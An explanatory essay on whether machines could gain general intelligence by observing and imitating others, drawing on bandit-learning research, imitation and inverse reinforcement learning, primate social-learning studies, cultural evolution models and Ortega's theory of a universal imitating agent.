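# Learning by observing others as a route to general intelligence in machines

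## What can one system learn by observing another?

Learning by observing others means gaining knowledge or skill from what another agent does, either watched live or studied from a record. Borsa, Munos and Piot (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as learning that depends on observing, retaining and possibly replicating another agent's behaviour. People learn a great deal this way, and roboticists have used versions of it for decades to teach machines single tasks. Some researchers go further and propose that a machine could become generally intelligent largely by observing, modelling and imitating other agents.

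The *observer* is the system that learns. The *demonstrator* is the agent it watches, which may be a person or a machine, an expert or a beginner. A *policy* is a rule that determines an agent's next action based on what the agent has seen so far.

### Watching someone play two slot machines

Suppose a woman at a casino is playing two slot machines. Each pull returns either a coin or nothing, and she does not know which machine pays more often. She tries both, gradually plays the left one less, and ends up playing the right one almost every time. An observer behind her sees every pull but none of the payouts. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) starts from almost the same situation.

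The observer can learn the player's actions, such as playing the right-hand machine. It can copy them without knowing why she chose them, and this can work well. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) presents an algorithm for a casino in which each machine also has a visible, changing price. The algorithm learns to play almost as well as the player does from the prices and her choices, without seeing any payouts. However, copied actions are useful only on the same machines and only to someone who wants what she wants.

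The observer can also work out the gambler's goal. Presumably she wants coins, but she might just like the lights on the right-hand machine, and her pulls could look the same either way. An observer who knows the goal can pursue it by other means, at another machine or outside the casino.

Knowing the goal in turn helps the observer learn about the machines. If she wants coins and keeps playing the right-hand machine, it probably pays better. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people reason this way. Its 43 participants watched agents choose between slot machines that dispensed food, but never saw which food came out. They knew in advance that one agent shared their tastes and another had dissimilar ones, and they sometimes had to play the machines themselves for food they would have to eat.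 Copying the dissimilar agent would have got them the food they liked least. They picked their own best machine about equally often after watching either agent, though they did somewhat worse overall with the dissimilar one. A model in which people infer what the machines dispense fitted their choices better than models in which people copy the agent, including one that could reverse the choices of an agent with different tastes.

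An observer learns more about the machines from a demonstrator who is still learning than from an expert. An expert plays the right-hand machine from the first pull, which reveals only that it is the better one. When a learner gives up on the left-hand machine depends on how much worse it is, so her choices also carry information about the size of the gap. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) prove that for certain known playing strategies, an observer can estimate the gap from one player's choices alone. They also prove that if she pulls the worse machine n times on average, any estimator has a worst-case expected error of at least 1/(16√n). Halving that bound requires four times as many pulls of the worse machine. The gap can't be estimated from the choices of a demonstrator who pulls at random for a fixed period and then settles on whichever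 machine did better, because they show only which machine that was.

Strictly speaking, her choices reveal what she believes about the machines, and she may be wrong. Petriconi and colleagues therefore try to recover her beliefs. In their basic case she picks each machine with probability

q = v((μ − κ) / σ)

where μ is the payout she expects from that machine, σ is her uncertainty about it, v is a known rising curve, and κ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. Given her starting uncertainty and the randomness of the payouts, the observer can compute σ from her past pulls, so running the formula backwards yields the gap between her two values of μ. Suppose that v is the cumulative bell curve and σ is 0.1 for both machines. If she plays the right-hand machine 80% of the time, she believes that it pays about 0.17 coins more per pull. The calculation becomes fragile as she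 makes up her mind. A rate of 99% implies a gap of 0.47 and a rate of 99.9% a gap of 0.62, so a tiny misjudgement of her habits changes the answer a lot.

Her method of finding out is a different sort of thing to learn. One well-known method, the upper confidence bound rule, which Guo and colleagues study in their demonstrators, gives each machine the score

average payout so far + √(2 log T / n)

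where T is the planned number of pulls and n is the number of times she has pulled that machine. She always plays the machine with the higher score. The added term is large for a machine she has hardly tried, so she keeps testing it until the evidence against it is strong.

If two new machines replace the old pair, "Play the right-hand one" is useless, and so is every fact about the old machines. The player's goal still applies, but it does not show anyone how to reach it. The scoring rule still works because it does not refer to any particular machine. That is why only the method counts as *general-purpose learning*, the ability to acquire new skills in many unfamiliar tasks. The scoring rule is a very limited example because it only chooses among repeated gambles. A general-purpose method would also have to work for tasks such as learning Portuguese.

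The demonstrator's learning method is also hard to observe. It turns past results into next choices, so an observer who cannot see the payouts has little hope of recovering it. Guo, Petriconi and their colleagues assume a method, or a family of methods, in order to recover the facts. The facts are easy to learn when the payouts are visible. In the model of *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do* (2020), an observer who sees a machine's payout moves its own estimate of that machine a fixed fraction of the way towards that payout. But this observer already has a learning rule and takes only data from the demonstrator. Collette's participants also already knew how to learn, and learned only some facts about food machines.

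People watching a learner try to infer how it learns, though less often than they infer other things about it. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed nine people recordings of a program learning to cross a simulated frozen lake. The viewers made 50 remarks about its decisions, 36 about its knowledge, 23 about its goals and only 18 about how it learned. They were also sometimes wrong, as when they thought the program wanted to reach the exit safely, although nothing in its rewards encoded safety. Nine interviews are weak evidence, but a follow-up with 34 people supported the same four categories.

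### What "general intelligence" means here

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) follows the AI researcher François Chollet in defining intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new knowledge, skills and behaviours in many different settings. Here, "general intelligence" likewise means general-purpose learning at a high level. Other definitions measure what a system can already do. Alan Turing's imitation game (1950), in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, tests performance, as does any definition that requires human-level work in most occupations. A machine that had copied a thousand human trades might pass a test of performance and still be unable to learn another trade.

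### Imitation, emulation and social learning

Researchers who study animal behaviour have terms for some of these distinctions. The broadest is *social learning*, which means learning influenced by observing or interacting with another animal or its products. Whiten and van de Waal (2018) take this definition from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes in *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development*. In *imitation* the observer copies the form of the other's actions, while in *emulation* it brings about the same result by different means. An observer that pulls the right-hand lever because the woman did is imitating her. One that sees she wants coins and finds a better machine across the room is emulating her. Social learning need not involve either. In a field experiment that Whiten and van de Waal describe, all 27 infant vervet monkeys ate corn of the colour their mothers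 ate, though corn of another colour was just as palatable.

Definitions of imitation vary. *Social learning in humans and other animals* treats it as adopting the demonstrator's goal and copying the sequence of actions, which would exclude mindless copying. The roboticist Stefan Schaal, in *Is Imitation Learning the Route to Humanoid Robots?* (1999), says "true" imitation also requires the behaviour to be new to the imitator. Here, imitation means reproducing what the demonstrator does, whether or not the observer understands the purpose.

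### How machines learn from demonstrations

The usual alternative to learning from others is *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its own actions. It looks for the policy that maximises

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

which is the expected sum of its rewards, with γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At the casino such an agent would have to feed in its own coins. With two machines that is cheap. Schaal's example of a case where it is hopeless is Honda's humanoid robot, which had 30 independently controlled movements. Even with three possible commands for each, the robot faced more than 10¹⁴ combinations at every instant. A demonstration narrows the search to the few that are any use.

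*Behavioural cloning* does without rewards. It treats the record of a demonstration as a list of questions with right answers: in situation s, she did a. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise

Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

the sum, over the whole record, of the log-probability that the policy gives to the action she actually took. If she pulled right 80 times in 100, and the policy has no information to tell one pull from another, the maximum lies at exactly 80% right. Give the policy her earlier pulls and payouts as input and the same formula favours something richer, since the best way to predict her next pull is now to reproduce the rule by which she learns (the idea behind *algorithm distillation*). Cloning tends to need a lot of data, because small errors compound as they carry the copy into unfamiliar situations.

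*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward that would explain her behaviour. In the version that Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, take as their starting point, rewritten here with rewards in place of costs, the observer chooses a reward function to maximise

R(D) − max over π of [R(π) + H(π)]

R(D) is the total that the demonstrator's behaviour would earn under that reward function, R(π) is the total for any policy π, and H(π) measures how random the policy's choices are. A reward function is a good candidate if no policy does much better under it than the demonstrator's. The observer can then use the reward in new surroundings where the demonstrator's actions would be wrong. But infinitely many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, as Guo and colleagues point out. Watching a learner may help here too. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning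 from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a series of the learner's policies and looks for the reward that accounts for each change from one to the next.

Ho and Ermon's own proposal was to skip the reward. If the observer only needs to act as the demonstrator does, it can match her distribution of behaviour directly, by minimising

d(ρ(π), ρ(D)) − H(π)

where ρ describes how often an agent meets each situation and takes each action there, and d is a measure of the distance between two such distributions. In *adversarial imitation* a second network learns to tell the observer's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and training changes the observer's policy until the network can no longer do so. The observer has to act, to produce behaviour for the comparison, but it never receives a reward from the task itself.

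In these forms, all three methods need a record of actions. A video shows a hand moving and omits the commands that moved it, a difficulty that Schaal raised in 1999. One remedy is to guess. A model can learn from a smaller set of recordings, with actions included, which action turns one picture into the next. It then fills in the missing label for each moment of the video:

âₜ = the action a that maximises p(a | oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

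where oₜ and oₜ₊₁ are successive frames. Ordinary cloning can proceed from there, provided that the two bodies are similar enough for the same action to have the same effect. Where they differ, the observer faces what cognitive scientists call the correspondence problem, that of translating the sight of another's movement into a movement of its own.

These methods store what the observer learns in a network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent might also learn from a new demonstrator after training, while its weights stay fixed. The Cultural General Intelligence Team set out to achieve this.

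### Text as recorded behaviour

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word (more exactly, the next fragment of a word) in a vast collection of mostly human writing. Training maximises

Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Training a language model to predict the next word uses the formula for behavioural cloning, where the text so far is the situation and the next word is the action. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. Heyes's definition of social learning includes learning from the products of others, so it covers learning from their texts.

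Texts record different kinds of behaviour. Reading a textbook proof is like watching the expert who sits down at the right-hand machine, because the proof gives the steps that worked and leaves out the failed attempts. Reading a laboratory notebook, or a forum thread in which someone slowly tracks down a bug, is more like watching the woman who is still finding out. Such records at least contain material from which a model could learn a method. Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, often with reinforcement learning, so the finished model has learned from more than observation.

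### Origins of the idea

In 1950 Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He had tried teaching a simple "child machine" by reward and punishment, without much success. A pupil taught only this way, he argued, receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted other channels, such as a language for giving orders. His machine would therefore have learned more by instruction than by observation. In the early 1960s the psychologist Albert Bandura showed how much children learn by watching. In his best-known experiments, nursery-school children saw an adult attack an inflatable doll and later repeated the blows. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* describes the general finding that a learner can perform a behaviour it has observed without practice or direct reward.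 Schaal brought the question to robotics in 1999, when he asked whether imitation was the route to humanoid robots. He concluded cautiously that demonstrations could speed up learning, but that no existing approach had settled how a robot should represent what it sees or turn it into movement. He also noticed that a robot can copy another robot's policy without knowing the teacher's goal. This makes copying much simpler, but the student then cannot improve on its own unless someone supplies a reward signal.

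## Why expect general intelligence to come from observing others?

The case for the idea starts from people. They can learn an enormous variety of things, and most of what any one person can do came from somebody else, including speech and long division. If learning from others made people so capable, a machine that learned from others might become just as capable. The argument has three premises:

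- Human generality owes much to social learning.
- Machines can reproduce the mechanism by which people learn from one another.
- A machine that reproduces it will gain general-purpose learning as well as copies of other agents' skills.

### What people owe to other people

In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of the Polar Inuit, a small group in north-west Greenland. None of the survivors could make a kayak or a bow. The group needed both for hunting, but nobody reinvented them for about four decades, until Inuit from around Baffin Island brought the knowledge back in the 1860s. Human skill clearly depends on other people. But the Polar Inuit learned to build kayaks quickly once they had someone to copy, so they had kept their ability to learn. The argument that machines could gain general intelligence by observing others works only if social learning explains that ability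 as well as particular skills.

Psychologists disagree about what sets human learners apart. Larger brains may have given people better memory, faster learning and sounder reasoning about everything. According to the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, children differ from apes early on mainly in their skill at learning from others and communicating with them, and they acquire their other abilities through that skill. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these two explanations against each other in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. Children too young for school should beat apes at every kind of task if larger brains help with everything, but only at social tasks if the cultural intelligence hypothesis is right.

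The team gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks concerned space, quantity and cause. The social ones concerned learning from a demonstration, communication, and understanding what others see or intend. These are some of the scores:

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
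| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Grasping what someone tried and failed to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. About two thirds of the children's lead comes from the demonstration task, which had only three trials per participant. The overall social score is the average of three scales, and this task makes up one of them by itself. If only the other two scales were averaged, the lead would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20.

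The demonstrators were human, which may have favoured the children, although Herrmann and colleagues say that earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no sign that a partner of the apes' own species made a difference. The children also beat the chimpanzees at three of the four tasks about causes, which is a bigger problem for the cultural hypothesis. The researchers concede that the human speciality might be a grasp of hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example. Children would then be good at social learning because they reason well about causes, whereas the cultural hypothesis proposes the reverse.

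Dogs are evidence against the idea that social skill alone produces general intelligence. Herrmann and colleagues point out that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks but worse on physical ones. Dogs can follow a person's pointing finger, but this ability does not lead them to learn complex physical skills.

Among primates, species that learn from one another also tend to invent things. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* describes how Simon Reader and Kevin Laland gathered reports of innovation, tool use and social learning, and found that the three tend to occur in the same groups of species. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchin monkeys account for 96% of the recorded tool use. In 2011 Reader, Reinmar Hager and Laland compared 62 species and added deception and the extraction of hidden food. All five measures were correlated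 across species, as they would be if some species were more intelligent than others. Such counts cannot show whether social learning produced the intelligence or the other way round.

Orangutans offer a hint that learning from others can lead to better learning in general. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than their close relatives on Borneo. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where they live in similar conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The proposed explanation is that apes with more chances to learn from others came under stronger selection for general learning ability. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes a possible feedback loop, in which better brains lead to more reliance on culture, which favours better brains. However, this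 is only one pair of species, and the Sumatrans' more cautious and gentler exploration may also have helped them.

Even if the explanation is right, it concerns natural selection over a very long time. Orangutans that learned well from their mothers left more offspring, but no orangutan got a better brain just by watching its mother. Similarly, watching people would not put a machine through the process that improved the apes' brains, unless its designers also selected or trained it for the ability to learn.

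The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that evolution gave people a special ability to imitate. Her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets* argues that children learn to imitate by ordinary association. A baby opens her hand and sees it open, or smiles and sees her father smile back. After many such pairings, the sight of a movement triggers the command for making it. This would solve the correspondence problem without special machinery, which would help anyone trying to build a machine that imitates. But it also means that imitation is a product of an existing capacity to learn. Heyes still gives culture a large part in human intelligence, because she thinks that people pass on ways of thinking as well as facts and skills. If she is right, people acquire some of their learning methods from one another, as the argument about machines requires.

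Other psychologists, among them Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, give more credit to individual reasoning. They think that other animals have specialised abilities fitted to particular environments, while people can improvise in almost any environment by working out causes and effects, then use language to share the results. The Polar Inuit are evidence against the idea that a clever person can work out how to build a kayak when she needs one. But somebody had to think of each improvement to the kayak, because copying alone would have preserved the first, poor design.

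### When copying leaves everyone no better off

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying need not raise a group's average success, even though it spares people the effort of finding things out for themselves.

Suppose knowing the right way to find food is worth 10 units. Anyone can work it out alone, but this takes 4 units of effort, which leaves 6. Copying a random member of the previous generation takes no effort, but each generation there is a 10% chance that conditions change and the old methods stop working.

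The first few copiers do very well. Nearly everyone they might copy has worked out the answer, so they go wrong only when conditions have just changed, and they average 9. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and a method may pass through many hands without anyone checking it. Let p be the share of the population that copies and q the long-run chance that a copier has the right method. A copier is right if conditions have stayed the same and the person she copied was right, so

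q = 0.9 × [(1 − p) + pq]

which gives

q = 0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

When half the population copies, q is 0.82 and copiers average 8.2. When five people in six copy, q is 0.6 and copiers average 6, the same as people who work things out alone. Copying spreads as long as copiers do better, so the population settles at this point, where everyone averages 6, just as they would if nobody copied. At the casino, a line of people who each copied the person in front could keep playing the right-hand machine long after the management had changed its settings.

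The result changes if copiers check what they copy. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1995 that social learning raises a population's average only if it also improves what individuals find out for themselves. Suppose everyone copies first, tests the method at no cost, and pays the 4 units to work out a new one only if the old one fails. Everyone then ends up with the right method, and people have to pay in only one generation out of ten. The average is

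10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6

A person who copied blindly in this population would average 9, so blind copying would no longer spread. Improvements can also build up over generations if people start from the copied method and work to improve it. *A Minimal Model of the Interaction of Social and Individual learning* (2020) lists trust, reputation, cooperation and science as further necessary mechanisms.

Rogers's population also ends up at an average of 6 because copying spreads whenever it benefits the individual. The designer of a population of machines can set the share of copiers directly. If half of them copied, the average would be 7.1, even with no checking.

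Copying looks more favourable, at least for the copier, in a computer tournament that Luke Rendell and colleagues reported in 2010. The 104 entries were strategies for a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs differed and kept changing. In each round an agent could try a new behaviour, observe someone else's, or use one it already knew. The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observation. The other agents mostly used the best behaviours they knew, so observing one at random tended to reveal a good behaviour. But when a whole population used a single strategy, the tournament's most successful strategies tended to produce lower average payoffs than the others did. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) concludes that social learning may limit itself. Where innovation takes substantial resources, imitators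 can outcompete innovators, which leaves less worth imitating.

### Hints for a learner that is stuck

Rogers treated social learning as a way to save effort. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that it also lets people learn things they would almost never learn alone. Bengio (2012), in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, supposes that a brain learns much as a neural network does, through many small adjustments:

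θ ← θ − αg

Here θ stands for the strengths of all the connections, g is an estimate of how the error changes as those strengths change, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The process is like a ball rolling through a landscape in which height represents error. The ball may settle in a shallow hollow, called a *local minimum*, and small downhill steps will never get it out, even if there is a much deeper valley elsewhere.

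Bengio expects this to happen more often with abstract concepts, because they need many layers of processing and networks with many layers were harder to train. In the experiments he describes, no two training runs ended at the same solution. Networks that first learned one layer at a time reached much better solutions, which networks with random starting weights did not find by chance.

Another person can help a child learn by naming things. Suppose a mother and her son look at the same animal, and she says "dog". If the boy's brain tries to predict what she will say, its error now includes mistakes about words as well as sights. This may free him from a local minimum, where no small change to the connections in his brain would have reduced the error from sights alone. To predict the word correctly, the higher layers of his brain have to tell dogs from other animals. His mother can help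 him this way without knowing anything about the connections in either brain.

This explains how a concept can spread, though someone still has to discover it. Bengio compares a society to a large parallel search in which people start in different places and some happen to end up with better ideas. Parallel search only speeds up discovery in proportion to the number of people, but combining ideas can speed it up far more. Suppose a good boat needs the right hull, paddle and covering, with 100 options for each. One person who tries complete boats at random has a million combinations to try. Three people who each perfect one part and share the results have only 300 options to try between them. This depends on being able to judge each part separately, and Bengio admits that the value of an idea usually depends on the ideas around it.

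*Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) tested whether guidance makes such concepts easier to learn. Each small black-and-white image contained three shapes, rotated by quarter turns and sometimes doubled in size. A network had to decide whether all three were the same shape. Ordinary methods that received only the images and the right answers did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then split the network in two, training the lower part to recognise which shape was where and the upper part to decide from that output whether the shapes matched. With these hints the network learned the task well, although not perfectly.

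The experiment supports the hypothesis less than it first seemed to, because the hints helped a weak network a lot but a better one could learn the task without them. Ramapuram and Webb (2018) trained such a network in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*. It had 98.5% fewer parameters than the original network without hints, and it used newer standard techniques for setting the starting weights and keeping training stable. With 80,000 training images its error was 1%, compared with 6.7% for the best network with hints in the original experiment. With 486,000 images it made no mistakes. Even a copy of the original network without hints made some progress when it trained for long enough.

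The hints were also much more generous than an observer normally gets. The experimenters told the network which shape was in each part of every image, whereas a child hears an occasional word and has to work out what it refers to. Gülçehre and Bengio note that people do not seem to need lessons on these shapes to do the task, though people already know a lot about shape in general. Gülçehre and Bengio also cite later work suggesting that training does not generally stall because of true local minima. Bengio's argument can still hold, because he counts any point where a learner can make no visible progress as an "effective" local minimum.

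Ramapuram and Webb then made a harder task, in which the network had to decide whether eight symbols formed matching pairs. Standard image-recognition networks did badly. One well-known type averaged 79%, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers got 100% with a network they had designed after studying the problem. Human insight helped here too, but it came through the network's design, without the network having to observe anyone.

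These experiments tested hints on a single network. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) proposes building groups of learning agents based on the mathematical principles behind cultural evolution. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind likewise hope that cultural evolution can be an algorithm for producing more generally intelligent agents (*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, 2022).

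Machines already reproduce part of the mechanism on a huge scale. Bengio's learner improves by predicting what other people will say, and so does a language model during pretraining. One difference is that his learner sees the same scene as the speaker and can connect the words with it. A model trained only on text can't do this, but one trained on captioned pictures comes closer to what he described.

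### Rewarding agents for imitation

*Imitative Reinforcement Learning as an AGI Approach* suggests reproducing the motive for imitation as well. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. This forum post dates from a time when machine learning still did badly at natural language, and its author suspected that this was because people learn language by imitation and machines did not. The proposal is to reward agents for imitating one another in addition to rewarding them for meeting basic needs. In symbols, each agent would receive something like

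r = r(needs) + β · r(imitation)

where β sets how much imitation counts.

The extra reward is meant to encourage learning before a skill becomes useful. A goal such as "acquire food" gives a beginner very little guidance, because complex skills help achieve it only after long practice. Babies start to talk years before they could know what talking is useful for. The author thinks they do it because they hear adults talk and get a burst of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, when they talk back. Evolution had little time to redesign the brain after humans and chimpanzees diverged, but the author argues that it might have had enough to connect social behaviour more strongly to an existing reward system.

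One commenter asked for evidence that imitation is more rewarding for people than for chimpanzees, and the post contains none. The tests by Herrmann and colleagues fit the idea, since the children made far better use of demonstrations. But the tests measured success at the tasks, not how rewarding anyone found imitation, so the children may have understood the demonstrations better.

The proposal also needs someone worth imitating. If every agent starts out ignorant, they can all collect the full imitation reward by standing still together. The reward for basic needs works against this, but only if some agent happens to find a better behaviour. In some cases agreement is all that matters. Bengio expects agents that try to predict one another's words to drift towards a common language, and it matters little which one. Agreement is not enough when agents choose which mushrooms to eat, because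 some are poisonous.

A broader version of the thesis holds that intelligence comes from observing other intelligent systems, interacting with them and continuing to learn from them. In this view, each kind of record of human behaviour, such as photograph labels or writing, is like a shadow that human intelligence casts on one wall, and shows only part of it. A model that learns from text therefore comes to behave like a person only in writing. The remedy would be to add other kinds of records, such as speech, facial expressions, movement and the handling of objects, until together they cover nearly everything that people do.

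More kinds of records would teach a machine more skills, but it is less clear that they would reveal how people learn. A video of the gambler's pulls would add little to a written record if both left out the payouts. The thesis also requires interaction, which implies that watching has limits. For example, someone who has seen a hundred people pick up an apple still has to learn by trying how hard to squeeze.

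### Why not copy the software?

Another commenter on the forum post questions why machines would need to imitate at all. Imitation among people, the commenter says, looks like a slow way to download software from one brain to another, and machines can copy software directly.

The objection that machines can copy skills instead of learning them by observation is right when the machines are identical. If one robot has learned to fold shirts, its owner can copy its weights to a thousand others of the same model, and each will fold shirts just as well. The copy also includes whatever ability to learn the original had. If the thousand robots watched a demonstration instead, they would learn less and take longer.

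But when the demonstrator is a person, there is no file to copy. The most obvious reason the forum post gives for imitation is that it lets computers draw on what people already know, and the objection doesn't affect that reason. Nor does it apply to a machine whose owner keeps its weights secret, since a rival can observe what the machine does but can't download it.

Copying also works badly when one machine needs a single skill from another. Bengio considered the equivalent problem for brains, where a connection's strength means something only in combination with the strengths of many others, so it is hard to see how one person could give another an idea as a list of connections. Artificial networks have the same problem. Two of them can behave identically with very different weights, because reordering a network's internal units along with their connections doesn't change what it computes.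 Engineers can sometimes average the weights of networks that started from the same parent, but they generally cannot move a skill between unrelated networks by copying weights. One network can, however, learn to reproduce another's behaviour however different their weights are.

Suppose one robot has learned to work in kitchens and another in warehouses. Overwriting the first robot's knowledge with the second's produces two warehouse robots. To do both jobs, the kitchen robot has to learn from the other while keeping what it knows. Bengio makes this point about people, who have to reconcile what a teacher tells them with what they already believe. He adds that ideas can spread one at a time. A scientist can adopt a colleague's theorem without adopting the colleague's other beliefs, whereas genes are passed on as a whole genome, good and bad together.

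So the objection weakens the comparison with humans, but it does not rule out imitation. People may depend on imitation partly because they cannot copy skills directly from one another's brains. Machines of the same kind can copy skills directly, but they still need a source of new ones.

### Where new knowledge would come from

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues start from this shortage. Today's large models learn from data that others produced, and the researchers argue that AI progress will increasingly depend on producing new data. Their example is the double-slit experiment, which revealed that light behaves like a wave. They argue that an algorithm that had learned everything people knew before the experiment could not have predicted the result. This claim may be too strong, because the physicist Thomas Young had already reasoned from the behaviour of sound that light should interfere with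 itself, but somebody still had to do the experiment to find out whether he was right.

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting and observing the results. But in a small, unchanging world, it eventually settles on the same actions in the same situations and has nothing left to learn from. Designers can reward it for curiosity, but then they have to decide what it should be curious about, and exploring takes time away from what it already does well.

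Other agents can keep giving a learner new problems. A beginner at chess that plays only against a grandmaster never wins, so a reward for winning teaches it nothing. Against another beginner, it wins about half its games and can learn which moves helped. As one improves, the other has to improve to keep up, so each keeps giving the other new problems at about the right level. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call it *compounding innovation* when agents, by using what they have learned, continually create new situations to learn from. They think something like this produced human culture, and with it the data that language models now learn from.

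Imitation is only one part of this account, which also includes competition for scarce resources, contests in which each side must keep up with the other, long-term relationships, language, and institutions that coordinate many people. The psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly distinguishes imitation from innovation. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say the usual machine methods of social learning cannot produce compounding innovation, because with these methods an agent can learn only behaviour that is already in its data. In current practice, they say, agents start with social learning and then refine what they have learned through reinforcement learning.

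Competition and cooperation have limits too. When two players have directly opposed interests, skilled play tends to narrow to a few strategies that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Too much cooperation can also be a problem. Ants and bees divide their work so thoroughly that their specialised castes have evolved smaller brains, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suspect that tightly controlled groups produce less novelty.

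A version of Rogers's problem appears when language models learn from text that language models wrote. If a model trains carelessly on its own output, the rarer kinds of text disappear a little more with each round, much as a method can go stale when it passes from copier to copier. But models have also improved by training on data they generated in more sophisticated ways, so the source of the data does not fully explain the problem. As with Rogers's copiers, much depends on whether anything checks the material before the next learner learns from it.

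Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues wrote in 2024 that algorithms for groups of agents still failed to produce compounding innovation, and that each of the mechanisms had brought only partial success by itself. They conjecture that a system combining all of them will do better, but leave open how much of the combination engineers should build in and how much should emerge from the agents' interactions.

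## What could an ideal observer learn by imitation?

Real observers have limited data and computing power, so when one fails to learn something, the cause may not be observation itself. Theorists can set those limits aside by imagining an observer that considers every possible explanation of what it sees. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, the AI researcher Pedro Ortega (2026) describes such an observer and proves that, under certain conditions, it would learn to act as its demonstrator would, and that its expected number of serious mistakes has a fixed limit however long it keeps acting.

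Ortega presents this as an alternative to defining an agent as something that maximises reward. A child learns how to apologise and what counts as rude without anyone giving her a score. In his theory, rewards are just one thing an agent may observe, along with demonstrations and instructions.

### Predicting with every possible program

Ortega builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose you see the digits 0101010101 and want to predict the next one. A program that prints "01" forever fits these digits. So does a program that prints "01" five times and then prints only ones. Solomonoff's method keeps every program that could have produced the digits, but gives more weight to shorter ones. Each program p starts with the weight

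w(p) = 2^(−length of p in bits)

so every extra bit halves it. The second program needs extra bits to specify when the pattern changes, so the method favours 0 as the next digit. In general, it gives a sequence x the probability

M(x) = Σ w(p) · νₚ(x)

where νₚ(x) is the probability of x according to program p. Programs that predict each new digit well gain weight at the expense of the others.

The method works for any source that a program could imitate. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out, its predictions become accurate once it has seen enough. This is because the sum includes the true program, μ, so that

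M(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x)

If μ is 100 bits long, the method may give the whole sequence a probability up to 2¹⁰⁰ times too low. This limit stays the same however long the sequence gets, so over a million digits the error averages less than 0.01% per digit.

Ortega applies the method to interactions. Each of his programs generates a complete record of what an agent does and how the world responds. The world here includes everything except the agent, so any demonstrator is part of it. The agent uses the weighted programs to predict the next entry in the record. If that entry is its own action, it draws an action at random from its prediction and carries it out. This is equivalent to picking one program at random, in proportion to its current weight, and doing what that program would do.

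### How an agent can deceive itself

An agent that acts on its own predictions can mistake its guesses for knowledge. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A system that has watched her many times can infer that whichever box she opens contains the prize.

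Now the system has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It has two hypotheses, "the prize is in box 1" and "the prize is in box 2", and gives each a probability of ½. It therefore predicts each choice with probability ½, and happens to pick box 1. If it treats this choice as though the expert had made it, it calculates

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

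The system is now certain that it will find the prize, although it chose at random. It would have been just as certain if it had chosen box 2. The expert's choice was evidence because she knew where the prize was, but the system's own choice provides no information about the boxes. The correct probability is still ½ until the system looks inside.

In a longer task, false evidence of this kind can outweigh the real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines. The best paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which machine was best and played it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An agent that counts its own pull as the expert's multiplies the odds that the machine it pulled is the best, compared with any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull pays nothing, the loss divides those odds by only 0.75/0.25 = 3. The odds still double, so the agent becomes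 more confident in a machine each time it loses on it.

This agent settled on the wrong machine in two of its three runs of 20 pulls, and in one of them it played the same bad machine 19 times. An agent that learned only from the payouts tried more machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each of its three runs. Six runs prove little by themselves, but the arithmetic explains the difference.

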